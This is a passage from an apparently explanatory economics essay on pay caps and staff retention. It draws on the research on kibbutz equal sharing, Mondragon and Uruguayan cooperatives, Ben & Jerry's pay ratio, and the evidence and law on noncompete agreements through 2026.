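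Some of the pay history supports this. Even after RTÉ corrected the figures, Tubridy's pay had fallen from €752,950 in 2012 to €545,000 in 2019, and he stayed. Duffy accepted a cut from €392,494 to €351,000 between 2019 and 2021. Byrne's pay dropped from €350,000 in 2021 to €280,000 in 2023, although she had also given up a television programme. Kielty renewed his contract under the cap.

Kenny's history suggests the opposite. RTÉ cut his pay from €950,976 in 2008 to €728,417 in 2012, and he joined Newstalk in 2013. Without knowing what Newstalk offered Kenny or Byrne, an outsider cannot tell whether it outbid RTÉ or attracted them with something else.

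The argument depends on how many employers want the same presenter. She will leave for money only if another employer values her above the cap, which is more likely when there are more employers. Ireland has few national talk stations, so RTÉ is in a stronger position than the BBC. But Tubridy's move to London shows that employers outside Ireland can also want an Irish presenter. A 2008 review for the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, found that the BBC was not systematically paying its stars above market rates.

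A public cap also lets rivals see how much they must offer to outbid the broadcaster. Suppose Newstalk thinks a presenter is worth €320,000 a year. While RTÉ pays her €350,000, Newstalk has no reason to compete. Once RTÉ can pay only €250,000, Newstalk can offer her €260,000 and still gain €60,000, so Newstalk benefits from her lower pay and RTÉ loses her.

A presenter's value to a rival depends largely on how many listeners she would bring. The more people tune in for her rather than for the programme, the more competitors will pay for her and the more of its audience RTÉ will lose if she goes. A cap is therefore most likely to drive out the presenters whose departure would do the most damage. McCullagh's success suggests that RTÉ's mid-morning audience is mainly loyal to the programme, whereas many of Bruce's listeners seem to have been loyal to him.

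The cap can save only a little money. RTÉ (2024) put the total cost of its highest-earning presenters at less than 1 per cent of its operating costs. The cap's main benefit is the trust it may restore, which matters to a broadcaster that needs the public to pay a licence fee.

Broadcasters can also become less dependent on individual presenters. When Jinek left for RTL and the host of the other late-night talk show decided to stop, Dutch public broadcasters created a daily talk show with a different pair of presenters each night, rather than look for two new stars. This meant that no single departure could take the programme off the air.

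## How have cooperatives kept pay nearly equal when members can leave?

Members of a cooperative own the organisation and vote on its rules, including limits on their own pay, whereas RTÉ's presenters and Italy's railway managers had no say in theirs. Some members have voted for limits far stricter than any government's. On the Israeli kibbutz, a communal village with its own farms and factories, everyone received an equal share of the income for most of the twentieth century, although an engineer could leave at any time for a better-paid job in the city.

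### Equal sharing on the kibbutz

Young socialists from eastern Europe founded the first kibbutz in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. By 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members. Members pooled everything they earned, including salaries from jobs outside the kibbutz. They had no private property, so a member who left gave up her house and her share of the land, the factories and the swimming pool.

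Equal shares give people little reason to work hard. Abramitzky (2007) argues in *The Limits of Equality* that gossip and social pressure largely solved this problem in kibbutzim, because members worked, ate and raised their children together. A veteran of the first kibbutz recalled that a man who had shirked was treated so coldly at dinner that he left the next morning. Equal shares also attract people who would earn little elsewhere, so kibbutzim screened outside applicants. But neither gossip nor screening could stop an able member from leaving.

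Abramitzky treats equal sharing as a kind of insurance. Young people agree to share before they know how much they will be able to earn, which protects those who turn out to earn little. Sharing becomes harder to sustain once those who can earn a lot discover that they could do better alone.

Suppose half the members turn out to be able to earn θH a year outside and the other half only θL. They produce the same amounts inside the kibbutz, and its common wealth provides each member with a further K a year. Equal sharing then gives everyone (θH + θL)/2 + K. The abler members stay only if this is at least θH, which means that

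K ≥ (θH − θL) / 2.

If the two groups could earn €60,000 and €20,000, common wealth has to be worth at least €20,000 a year per member. With less than that, the kibbutz must pay the abler members €60,000 to keep them and divide what remains among the others:

| Common wealth per member (K) | Pay of abler members | Pay of the others |
|---:|---:|---:|
| €0 | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| €10,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |
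| €20,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |

Members share nothing without common wealth, which makes equality possible because they lose their part of it when they leave. If they could take that part in cash, an able member could choose between an equal share inside the kibbutz and €60,000 outside plus her part of the wealth. She would leave however rich the kibbutz was.

### Who left and who joined

In the model, the ablest members are the first to leave. *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (Abramitzky, 2004) tested this by linking the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995. Kibbutzim still shared income equally during this period. Of 3,768 people who lived on a kibbutz in 1983, 986 had left by 1995, about a quarter. Among those of working age for whom the census recorded enough detail, 54 per cent of leavers had finished high school, compared with 48 per cent of stayers. Only 13 per cent of leavers had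 low-skilled jobs, compared with 23 per cent of stayers. In a later regression analysis, members with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave.

Educated people tend to leave the countryside whether or not their village shares its income. *The effect of redistribution on migration* (Abramitzky, 2009) therefore also compared people who had left kibbutzim with people who had left other rural places, and found that the kibbutz leavers were more skilled than the others.

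Earlier studies by Israeli sociologists had found no such pattern. One followed a single high-school class for seven years and found no difference between leavers and stayers in talent test results or later jobs. Another used self-ratings of talent from young members of ten kibbutzim. The census study is far larger and doesn't rely on self-ratings, but it measures schooling and occupation, which depend only partly on talent.

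The few people who moved from the city to kibbutzim had earned less and had less wealth than similar people who stayed there, even though kibbutzim tried to screen out low earners. Equal pay therefore changed the membership through both entry and exit. But these years were unusual because a financial crisis lowered living standards on many kibbutzim. Braude (2019), reviewing Abramitzky's book on the kibbutz, advises caution in applying the results to longer periods.

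### What a debt crisis revealed

The kibbutz debt crisis made it possible to test whether shared wealth sustains equality. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to enlarge members' homes and improve dining halls, and high inflation had made the loans easy to repay. In 1985 a government programme brought inflation down but left borrowers facing very high interest rates. How much a kibbutz then owed depended a good deal on when it had borrowed.

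Until 1989, kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts and kept their living standards similar. That year the government, the banks and the kibbutzim set up a board that ended the guarantees, so each kibbutz had to rely on its own remaining wealth. Kibbutzim that had been about equally rich now differed in wealth, largely through luck.

Abramitzky compared the wealth and ideology of 184 kibbutzim after many had begun to pay members unequally. The wealth score combined credit ratings, capital and the government's assessment. The ideology score combined votes for socialist parties, the decline in those votes, and membership of Artzi, the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements. The table shows how the chance of keeping full equality, or of choosing one of the least equal pay systems, differed when a score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average kibbutz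 and one that outscored five sixths of the others).

| Change in the kibbutz | Chance of full equality | Chance of a very unequal system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wealthier | 13.6% to 25.8% | 56.8% to 35.6% |
| More ideological | 12.1% to 19.2% | 57.6% to 43.7% |

Wealth alone explains 14 per cent of the variation in equality among kibbutzim, ideology alone explains 6 per cent, and the two together explain 17 per cent, which leaves more than four fifths unexplained. Abramitzky concludes that economic forces mattered more than belief. The comparison somewhat understates the influence of belief, because votes for a socialist party are only a rough guide to whether members want to share their pay, and rough measures make an influence look weaker than it is. Some of the wealth may also be an effect of low exits, since a kibbutz that kept its best managers probably grew richer as a result.

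In the years before kibbutzim introduced unequal pay, wealthier ones also lost fewer members, but more ideological ones did not, at least when ideology is measured by votes.

Abramitzky left out the 16 religious kibbutzim, many of which still shared equally. They had strong beliefs and had also escaped the financial crisis, so either could explain the equal sharing.

### After equal pay ended

Many kibbutzim introduced pay based on market wages from 1998. By 2003, only 39 still shared everything equally. The most common choice was a "safety net" system, in which members kept much of what they earned and paid a kibbutz tax to support the old and the low-paid. The tax ranged from 20 to 50 per cent, whereas equal sharing had in effect taxed any extra earnings at 100 per cent.

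Moving away from equal pay was supposed to stop members leaving kibbutzim. Exits did fall in the few kibbutzim that moved early, but Abramitzky's evidence was mostly anecdotes and official reports. Exits had also been unusually high during the kibbutzim's financial crisis and might have fallen anyway.

The evidence on schooling is better. In *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies*, Abramitzky and Lavy (2014) used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare pupils from 74 kibbutzim that changed their pay between 1998 and 2000 with pupils from 33 that waited until 2003 or 2004. Relative to the later group, the early group's average score in the national school-leaving exams rose by 3.5 points, from a base of about 71, and the share who finished high school rose by 3.3 percentage points, from a base of 95 per cent. The same method found almost no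 difference between two groups of pupils who were both too early to be affected by the reform. In *The Effect of Changes in the Skill Premium on College Degree Attainment*, Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev later found a large rise in bachelor's degrees.

Equal pay had therefore probably deprived the kibbutzim of some skills, because young people had less reason to acquire them. A count of leavers would not include this loss. Abramitzky and Lavy cannot entirely separate this effect from other effects of the reform, such as changes in parents' incomes. A hospital or charity that recruits trained adults faces less of this risk, but its staff may still be slow to take on difficult training if their pay will stay the same.

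The reform also changed what members believed. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior and Free Market Norms*, found that market wages reduced members' support for joint ownership and left-wing parties but increased their support for the safety net. The debt crisis had already moved members to the right. According to Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, debt relief restored their trust in the leadership but did not reverse the change in their economic attitudes. The shift in voting lasted more than 20 years.

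These findings make it harder to separate wealth from belief as explanations. When a kibbutz lost its wealth, it became less able to keep pay equal, and its members became less inclined to want equal pay. After they voted for unequal pay, living under it moved them further from the founders' socialism. A board that temporarily relaxes a pay limit may later find that few of its staff want the limit back.

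### Mondragon's pay ratio

Mondragon, a group of about 80 cooperatives that began in a Basque town in 1956, limits how much more its highest-paid members can earn than its lowest-paid. In its early cooperatives, the limit was 3 to 1. As the businesses grew and ordinary firms offered managers and engineers far more, members voted to raise the limit, first to about 4.5 to 1 and later to about 6 to 1. Individual cooperatives set their own ratios, and some have gone higher.

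The ratio applies to members, and most workers in Mondragon's foreign subsidiaries are not members. A cooperative can therefore expand into low-wage countries without having to reduce its managers' pay.

In a commonly cited comparison, senior managers earn about 30 per cent less than those in similar local firms, and the lowest-paid members earn about 13 per cent more. A manager who could earn €200,000 elsewhere would therefore give up €60,000 a year, more than the average Italian manager lost to the salary cap. Yet Mondragon has run large industrial companies this way for decades. It promotes many of its managers from within, and many stay for their whole careers. This suggests that the ratio is tolerable, but it could still be harmful, since the best managers may have left. The decisions to widen the ratio suggest that members themselves thought it did some harm.

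A member who leaves Mondragon loses less than one who left a kibbutz. Each member has a capital account, which starts with an entry payment of roughly a year's low-end wages and grows with a share of the profits. She can't withdraw the capital while she works there, but she can take most of it when she leaves. The larger loss is probably security. When Fagor, the group's household-appliance maker, went bankrupt in 2013, Mondragon found jobs in other cooperatives or early retirement for most of its members, though they lost the savings in their capital accounts.

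Whole cooperatives can leave Mondragon too. In 2022 the members of Orona, a lift manufacturer, and Ulma, an industrial group, voted to leave. Both were among Mondragon's largest and most successful businesses, and they wanted more independence from its common decisions. Mondragon's cooperatives pool part of their profits to help weaker ones, so the strongest have much the same reason to leave as able members of a kibbutz.

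### High earners in Uruguay's cooperatives

*Equality Under Threat by the Talented* (Burdín, 2016) uses payroll records from 1997 to 2010 to study who leaves Uruguay's worker-managed firms. In these cooperatives, many of them in transport, each member has one vote and hired employees number no more than a fifth of the members. Pay was more equal than in ordinary firms. Workers near the bottom of the pay distribution earned about 18 per cent more than similar workers elsewhere, while those near the top earned about 4 per cent less.

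Among members with the same length of service, those who earned more than their cooperative's median were 3.7 times as likely to quit as those who earned less. For the top fifth, the figure was 4.5. Burdín measured ability by each person's pay rank within their firm, which is reasonable if cooperatives pay their more able members at least somewhat more.

Burdín used tax records from 2009 to 2012 to check whether high earners also leave ordinary Uruguayan firms more often than their colleagues, and found that they were less likely to leave. The comparison is imperfect because the cooperative records cover different years and the tax records can't identify resignations directly. But as the theory predicts, the gap in quitting between high and low earners was larger in cooperatives with more equal pay, and it widened when outside jobs became easier to find.

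The average leaver lost money, but leavers from the top fifth earned 7 to 9 per cent more after they moved. That was a small gain compared with what an Irish presenter or Dutch hospital director might make, and they may have left for it partly because they had little to lose. Most of the cooperatives owned their assets collectively, as kibbutzim did, but a bus cooperative, unlike a kibbutz, doesn't house its members or raise their children.

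Founding members were less likely to quit, and the difference in quit rates between high and low earners was smaller among them. Burdín suggests they believed more strongly in the cooperative. They may also have put more of their own money and work into it, and he accepts that his data cannot separate the two explanations.

The departures do not seem to have ruined the firms. In separate research, Burdín found that Uruguay's worker-managed firms were less likely to close than ordinary ones, and studies from several countries find cooperatives about as productive as other firms, or more so. Members who earn more than they would elsewhere may work harder and need less supervision, which could offset the loss of some talented colleagues. This probably helps a bus company more than a laboratory that depends on five specialists.

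### When Ben & Jerry's dropped its ratio

Companies that aren't owned by their staff can also adopt a pay ratio. The American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, known for its social campaigns, originally limited its highest salary to five times the lowest and raised the limit to seven times in 1990. In 1994, when its co-founder Ben Cohen decided to step down as chief executive, the company abandoned the ratio so that it could offer an outsider a competitive salary. It then hired Robert Holland, a former McKinsey consultant, on a basic salary of about $250,000.

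Holland left after less than two years. His successor, Perry Odak, also came from outside and improved the company's finances. In 2000 Ben & Jerry's accepted a takeover by Unilever, one of the world's largest food companies.

Dropping the ratio let Ben & Jerry's hire people whom seven times the lowest wage would not have attracted. The first of them didn't stay long, so a market salary didn't guarantee a good match. The company had sold shares to the public in the 1980s, and outside shareholders could profit from a takeover whatever the chief executive earned, so the higher pay shouldn't be blamed for the sale. A kibbutz had no outside shareholders, and its rules barred members from dividing up its property even if they dissolved it.

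### Does a forfeit protect the mission?

Equality lasted longest where leaving was expensive or belief was strong. The rule for who stays under a cap can include both. If f is the yearly value of what a person would lose by leaving, she stays when

w + m + f ≥ r,

where w is her pay, m the value she places on the mission and r her outside option.

Suppose again that a cap holds pay at 200, in thousands of euros a year. B values the mission at 120 and could earn 500 elsewhere, so she leaves unless she would forfeit at least 180. D doesn't care about the mission and could earn 250. If he joined before he had that offer, a forfeit of 50 is enough to keep him. A forfeit between 50 and 180 therefore keeps D but loses B, the committed expert. One large enough to keep B also keeps D, whereas low pay alone would give people like him a reason to leave.

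Losing able members mattered less for a kibbutz than it would for a charity, because a kibbutz existed largely for the welfare of its own members. In Abramitzky's model, an able member who must be paid her full market value adds nothing to the others' income, so they are no worse off if she leaves. If a tenants' charity loses its best lawyer, it loses cases, which harms tenants, who have no vote in the charity.

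Members who can't afford to leave can still change the organisation from inside. Kibbutzim with older members were more likely to give up equality, even though retired people gain from equal shares. Abramitzky argues that older members had most to lose if the young left, because they depended on younger members' income and could hardly leave themselves. Many kibbutzim kept their members by giving up equality, which had been a defining principle. Whether this was mission drift depends on what the mission was. According to Braude, Abramitzky argues in his book that the main economic benefit of a kibbutz may have been insurance rather than equality. Most kibbutzim kept much of that insurance.

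A dissatisfied cooperative member who can't afford to leave can at least vote against the leadership, whereas an employee who could lose shares by leaving, as was once the case at OpenAI, usually has no such vote.

On the kibbutz, common wealth predicted both whether members stayed and whether they kept equal pay, while belief, as far as votes can measure it, predicted only whether they kept equal pay. A charity might therefore keep its lawyers by offering a generous pension that they lose if they resign, but whether they go on choosing tenants over shopkeepers would still depend on what they believe.

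## Do noncompetes keep skilled people, and where do the leavers go?

A pension that staff lose when they resign makes leaving expensive, while a noncompete bars them from the job they would be most likely to resign for. The noncompete lowers the outside option r in the rule for who stays, w + m ≥ r, because most people's best alternative is with an employer that does similar work.

How far r falls depends on which jobs remain available. Suppose two engineers at a medical research charity each earn $200,000 a year and value its mission at $20,000. Both have offers from a company nearby and from another in California, where courts do not enforce noncompetes. Moving to California would cost each of them the equivalent of $50,000 a year.

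| Engineer | Nearby offer | Californian offer, less the cost of moving | Without a noncompete | With a noncompete |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| More able | $260,000 | $250,000 | Joins the nearby company | Moves to California |
| Less able | $230,000 | $200,000 | Joins the nearby company | Stays |

The noncompete halves the number of departures, but the charity and the region still lose the better engineer. The charity may also have lost candidates who heard about the clause and took other jobs. Noncompetes can slow departures, send leavers to other regions or fields, and make recruitment harder. A researcher who measures only the first of these effects will overestimate how well noncompetes work.

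### The law in late 2026

State law decides most American cases, and the federal government has failed to change that. In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a rule that would have banned new noncompetes nationwide and cancelled existing ones for everyone except senior executives. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, ruling that the agency lacked authority to issue it and had acted arbitrarily. The agency dropped its appeals in September 2025 and deleted the rule from the federal code in February 2026, according to the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026).

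The agency still brings cases against individual employers. In 2026 the FTC ordered Rollins, a pest-control company, to stop enforcing noncompetes against more than 18,000 workers. The clauses typically barred people from working in pest control within 75 miles of a Rollins branch for two years.

Members of Congress put forward two bills on noncompetes in the autumn of 2026. One would limit them for most workers (Congressman Scott Peters, *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*, 2026). The other would ban them for people who earn less than $100,000 (McGreevy, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul*, 2026).

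WorldatWork, an association for pay specialists, counts seven states that ban nearly all noncompetes: California, Minnesota, Montana, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Washington and Wyoming. Eight others restrict them heavily, mostly by banning them for workers below a certain income. Sam Peak of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that income thresholds remove most of the economic benefit of a ban, because high earners are the people who go on to found companies.

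California's ban on noncompetes dates from 1872. Workers there can sue an employer that tries to enforce one, according to the University of Kansas' *Noncompete Agreements in 2026*. Moving to California can also free someone from a noncompete signed elsewhere. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) describes a case in which a Californian court refused to uphold a Maryland company's noncompete against an employee who had left for a job in California.

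Washington's noncompete ban takes effect on June 30, 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) also bans forfeiture clauses that penalise people for taking another job, so employers cannot use those instead. Employers may still use confidentiality agreements, and for up to 18 months they may stop leavers from soliciting clients they had worked with.

Florida has moved in the opposite direction. Since July 2025, a state law has allowed employers to use noncompetes or garden leave of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county (Florida Senate, *2025 Summary of Legislation Passed*, 2025).

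In Britain, courts uphold a noncompete only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate business interest. A 2023 government plan to limit noncompetes to three months never became law. It would not have restricted garden leave, which Google DeepMind, an AI company based in London, has used for departing researchers. In a 2025 working paper, the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on options including a time limit, a complete ban and a ban below a salary threshold.

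### How many people have a noncompete

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021), in *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force*, surveyed 11,505 American workers and found that 38 per cent had agreed to a noncompete at some point and about 18 per cent had one when surveyed. Only a tenth had negotiated over it. Noncompetes were most common in skilled, well-paid jobs but also appeared in many low-paid ones.

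The economist Kate Reinmuth puts the current share higher, at 30 to 45 per cent of private-sector workers. The difference may depend on whether researchers ask employers, who know what their standard contracts contain, or workers, who may have forgotten or never read what they signed.

Employers also use noncompetes where they have no legal force. Marx and colleagues cite research that found 58 per cent of large listed companies in California used them despite the ban. Employers lose little by including such a clause, and some employees will obey it.

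### Do people stay longer?

Michigan legalised noncompetes by accident in 1985. A 1905 statute had made them void, but the legislature repealed it along with a batch of other old laws as part of an antitrust reform. Nothing in the legislative record suggests that anyone intended to change the rules for employees. Lawyers noticed the change soon afterwards and told their clients. Noncompetes that employers had already signed with their staff probably became enforceable at once.

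The accident is useful to researchers because employers did not lobby for it and inventors could not have prepared for it. In a 2009 study, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. After the change, inventors in Michigan switched employers about 8 per cent less often, relative to inventors in states that did not enforce noncompetes. The fall was about twice as large among people with narrow technical specialities, for whom nearly every suitable employer is a competitor.

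Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for employees of technology businesses. Its legislature reasoned that the islands are too small for a technology worker to find a job outside the area a noncompete covers. Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Locked In?*, found that the ban raised technology workers' mobility by 11 per cent and the wages of new hires by 4 per cent. Hawaii has few technology workers, and its employers are unusually isolated, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. But the ban in Hawaii raised mobility and legalisation in Michigan lowered it, even though the two changes involved different industries and came 30 years apart.

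If noncompetes hold down the wages that rivals must offer, they make it easier for a mission organisation to keep its own pay low.

The clearest evidence that the contract itself slows exit comes from an experiment that varied contracts from offer to offer, whereas the law in Michigan and Hawaii changed for everyone at once. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr worked with two competing finance firms that hired freelance recruiters on short contracts. About 14,000 job offers varied at random in pay, whether they included a noncompete, how prominent the noncompete was and how long it lasted. Removing the noncompete raised movement between competing employers by 36 to 52 per cent and workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12 to 17 per cent.

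Cowgill and colleagues found a much larger effect than Marx and colleagues found in Michigan. Marx and colleagues studied all inventors in a state, including many who had no noncompete or no wish to leave, while Cowgill and colleagues compared people with and without a noncompete. A freelance recruiter can also change firms without moving house or giving up a pension.

### Where Michigan's inventors went

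Marx and colleagues studied Michigan again in 2015, this time looking at inventors who left the state. Patents record where an inventor lives and usually who employs them, so the researchers counted a move when an inventor's next patent showed both a new state and a new employer. They included only inventors who were active before the reform, and only moves to ten states they classified as not enforcing noncompetes. They compared these inventors with similar ones who already lived in those ten states.

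The table gives the number of moves per 10,000 patents between 1975 and 1996. It splits inventors at the median twice, once by how often other patents cite theirs (a common measure of an invention's importance) and once by how many people they had worked with.

| Inventors | Michigan, before | Michigan, after | Comparison states, before | Comparison states, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 24 | 32 | 20 | 13 |
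| Fewer citations | 20 | 33 | 13 | 14 |
| More citations | 27 | 31 | 26 | 10 |
| Fewer collaborators | 25 | 22 | 17 | 11 |
| More collaborators | 21 | 51 | 29 | 20 |

For all inventors, moves per 10,000 patents rose from 24 to 32 in Michigan after the reform and fell from 20 to 13 in the other states, a difference-in-differences of 15 extra moves. The reform doubled the rate at which inventors left Michigan for a non-enforcing state, compared with the rate if Michigan had followed the other states' trend.

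The departure rate of collaborative inventors more than doubled in Michigan while it fell elsewhere, and the rate for less collaborative inventors hardly changed. A person with many collaborators probably hears about more jobs in other states and takes more of an organisation's working knowledge when she leaves.

The result for highly cited inventors is less convincing. Their rate in Michigan rose from 27 to 31, a smaller rise than among less cited inventors. They appear to have left in greater numbers only because the rate for highly cited inventors elsewhere fell from 26 to 10, and that fall is relevant to Michigan only if we assume parallel trends. But when Marx and colleagues left California and Connecticut out of the comparison, the rate in Michigan rose from 8 to 15 for highly cited inventors and stayed at 10 for the less cited.

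Several checks support the view that the law caused the moves. Inventors became less likely to leave Michigan for states that enforced noncompetes, whereas a weak economy would have made those moves more common too. Transfers within the same company, which a noncompete does not restrict, did not increase significantly. Neither did moves from neighbouring Ohio, whose law did not change. The pattern also held when the researchers excluded moves to California, whose weather and start-ups might have attracted people anyway, and when they excluded industries that were declining in Michigan.

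Only about 0.2 per cent of the 23,351 patents in the matched sample indicate a move, though, which implies roughly 50 moves in all. The choice of states is also open to question. Marx and colleagues count Minnesota and Washington among the states that did not enforce noncompetes, but Minnesota banned them only in 2023, and Washington began banning them in 2019, starting with lower earners. An inventor who moved to a state that upheld noncompetes would still have been bound by hers.

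Leaving the state is also harder than leaving the field. In separate interviews, Marx found that some people had left their industry when they changed jobs, although only one of them had received a legal threat. Marx and colleagues also describe a New York engineer who had a noncompete with an internet-search company and accepted an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. His old employer threatened to sue, so the competitor gave him a job in California instead.

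For a mission organisation, the worst outcome is sometimes that a departing employee changes field. If a specialist in childhood leukaemia spends two years writing insurance software because her contract bars her from doing cancer research elsewhere, her old employer keeps its knowledge from competitors, but children with leukaemia lose the benefit of her work.

### Do noncompetes put people off joining?

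There is less evidence on recruitment than on departures. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that people accepted noncompetes in return for higher pay. Many seemed not to know about the clause until the firm contacted them after the job had ended, so it probably did not deter them from joining.

Engineers also often learn about a noncompete late. In a 2009 survey that Marx and colleagues cite, employers in 70 per cent of cases asked for one only after the applicant had accepted the job. Waiting avoids losing candidates over the clause, but a charity that relies on its staff's goodwill risks losing it by surprising new hires after they have turned down other offers.

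We can't learn much from either finding about the most senior people. A freelance recruiter on a short contract has little reason to study its terms. But a surgeon who is about to buy a house and move her children to a new school may well ask a lawyer what would happen if she left. If the lawyer says she'd have to move again, she may want a higher salary or choose another hospital. No study has measured how often this happens.

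Other employers' noncompetes can also make recruitment harder. A new research charity that doesn't use them still cannot easily hire experienced scientists if most of those nearby have signed one. A noncompete is therefore most useful to an organisation when nearby employers don't use them. If every hospital in a city uses one, each keeps more of its own doctors but has fewer to choose from when it needs to hire.

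### Why research spending can rise while inventions fall

Employers spend more on research when noncompetes are easier to enforce, but they obtain fewer patents. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found both effects by studying changes in state law, and still reported them in a January 2026 revision.

The higher spending has to do with what economists call hold-up. Suppose a company pays $5 million to develop a new battery, and one engineer comes to understand it better than anyone else. She can then ask for a large raise by threatening to take what she knows to a rival. A company that expects this may decide not to start the project. A noncompete weakens her threat, so the company is more willing to invest.

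The fall in patents has other causes. Engineers who change jobs bring ideas that their new colleagues combine with their own, so when fewer people move, each employer has fewer ideas to build on. Johnson and colleagues also found that stricter enforcement reduced the number of new businesses.

Some invented figures show how research spending can rise while patenting falls. Suppose established companies in a state spend $100 million on research and obtain one patent per $1 million, while start-ups obtain another 20. After the state makes noncompetes easier to enforce, the companies spend $110 million. But because fewer ideas come in from outside, they obtain 0.85 patents per $1 million, or 93.5 in total, and start-ups obtain 10. The companies' spending has risen by 10 per cent, while total patents have fallen by 14 per cent, from 120 to about 104.

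A separate study by Reinmuth and Emma Rockall, whom Smith (2026) interviewed in *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas*, found a fall of about the same size. It used 26 changes in state law between 1991 and 2016 and estimated that an average-sized increase in the enforceability of noncompetes reduced patenting by about 14 per cent after five years. The fall was larger for the most novel patents and for companies with venture capital.

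Reinmuth and Rockall also studied Ohio, where until 2004 an employer had to give existing staff something in return for signing a noncompete, such as a raise. The state's supreme court then ruled that letting them keep their jobs was enough. Because no single state closely resembles Ohio, the researchers compared it with a weighted mix of states whose law had not changed. Patenting in Ohio fell well below that of the mix, and far fewer inventors moved between Ohio companies.

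Johnson and colleagues concluded that the fall in patents reflected a real fall in innovation. They had tested another possible explanation, that companies that trust their staff not to leave may keep inventions secret instead of patenting them.

All these results are for whole states. A single charity that adopts a noncompete may well keep more of its knowledge, while most of the harm falls on others. Whether the charity should care depends on its purpose. A cancer research institute wants new treatments to exist whoever discovers them, so slowing the spread of ideas hurts its mission even if its own laboratories do better. A laboratory that studies how to make viruses less dangerous might have good reason to want some of its methods to spread slowly.

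### The case for noncompetes

Conversable Economist's *noncompete agreements across high income countries* (2025) sets out the usual defence of noncompetes. Patents and trade secret law do not cover everything a company knows, so an employer who expects staff to leave will share important information with only a few of them and train the rest less. On this view, staff then learn less and the organisation does worse work.

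Some evidence suggests that enforcing noncompetes encourages employers to invest in training and research. In a 2019 study, the economist Evan Starr found that workers received about 14 per cent more training in states with average enforcement than would be expected in a state with none, though their wages were lower. The higher research spending that Johnson and colleagues found also supports this view.

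Confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce, although they seem to offer the same protection as noncompetes and leave people free to move. A former employer can easily find out where an engineer works, but it can rarely find out what she tells her new colleagues. This is the best practical argument for noncompetes, and it applies to mission organisations as much as to companies.

When Cowgill and colleagues removed the noncompete and left only a confidentiality agreement, they found no leakage of secrets and could rule out even small effects. The result would carry more weight if it came from people with more valuable secrets, since what a freelance recruiter learns in a few weeks is worth far less than the design of a new drug. Still, Starr (2026) reviews the wider research in *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses* and concludes that less restrictive terms appear to protect employers in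 many cases.

The legal scholars Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman challenge the evidence against noncompetes in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020). Much of the support for banning noncompetes began with a comparison between Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology district around Boston. The two were rivals in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley then pulled far ahead. Some scholars gave much of the credit to California's ban on noncompetes, which let engineers carry ideas from one company to the next.

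Barnett and Sichelman reply that the districts differed in many other ways. Boston's companies had specialised in minicomputers, which personal computers made obsolete. Californian employers had other ways to keep people and knowledge, including shares that staff receive only if they stay, trade secret lawsuits and invention assignment. California's ban was also a century old by the time Silicon Valley took the lead, so it can't explain the timing by itself. Reinmuth, whose results favour weaker enforcement, agrees that comparing California with Massachusetts cannot isolate the effect of noncompetes.

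They have similar doubts about Michigan, because its car industry was in trouble for much of the period and a general conclusion would rest on one state's experience. Marx and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by controlling for car patents and excluding declining industries. But a reader who distrusts both cases has far fewer older studies to rely on.

The criticism applies less to the newer research. Reinmuth and Rockall studied 26 law changes, all later than Michigan's, and compared each state with its own past instead of comparing California with everywhere else. Barnett and Sichelman were right in 2020 that the case for a ban was weaker than its supporters claimed. The evidence that noncompetes reduce invention has since become much stronger, while the evidence on training still favours noncompetes.

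### Noncompetes in hospitals and clinics

Mission organisations use noncompetes most often in health care. In a survey of primary care doctors in five states, Lavetti, Simon and White found that about 45 per cent of those in group practices had one. Brown, Flora and Brown surveyed behaviour analysts, who mostly treat autistic children, and about a third reported a noncompete. Many of these analysts work for companies, but nonprofit clinics also hire behaviour analysts and often use similar contracts.

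Doctors carry few trade secrets between employers, so their noncompetes mainly protect relationships with patients, who may follow a doctor to a new practice. Lavetti and colleagues found that practices referred more patients to doctors who could not take them elsewhere, and that the earnings of doctors with noncompetes grew faster. Without a noncompete, a young doctor may take longer to build up a list of patients, because older colleagues hesitate to share theirs.

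The FTC's failed rule would have left out many of these employers. The FTC Act covers companies that operate for their own profit or that of their members, and nearly three in five American community hospitals are private nonprofits. The agency said it could still act against a tax-exempt hospital whose income in fact served private interests, but it would have had to make that case for each hospital separately. For-profit hospital companies complained that nonprofit rivals could have hired their doctors freely while using noncompetes to keep their own.

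States have no such limit on their authority. Washington's ban applies to charities as well as companies. Fourteen states passed laws restricting noncompetes in health care within two years, according to Proskauer's *Trends in Recent Healthcare Restrictive Covenant Laws* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* reports that Maine and Utah largely barred them for health workers in 2026. A similar law took effect in Virginia that July, according to Djuric's *Virginia and Washington* (2026). Even Florida's law, which strongly favours employers, excludes licensed health practitioners.

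### Does keeping a doctor from nearby patients serve a charity's purpose?

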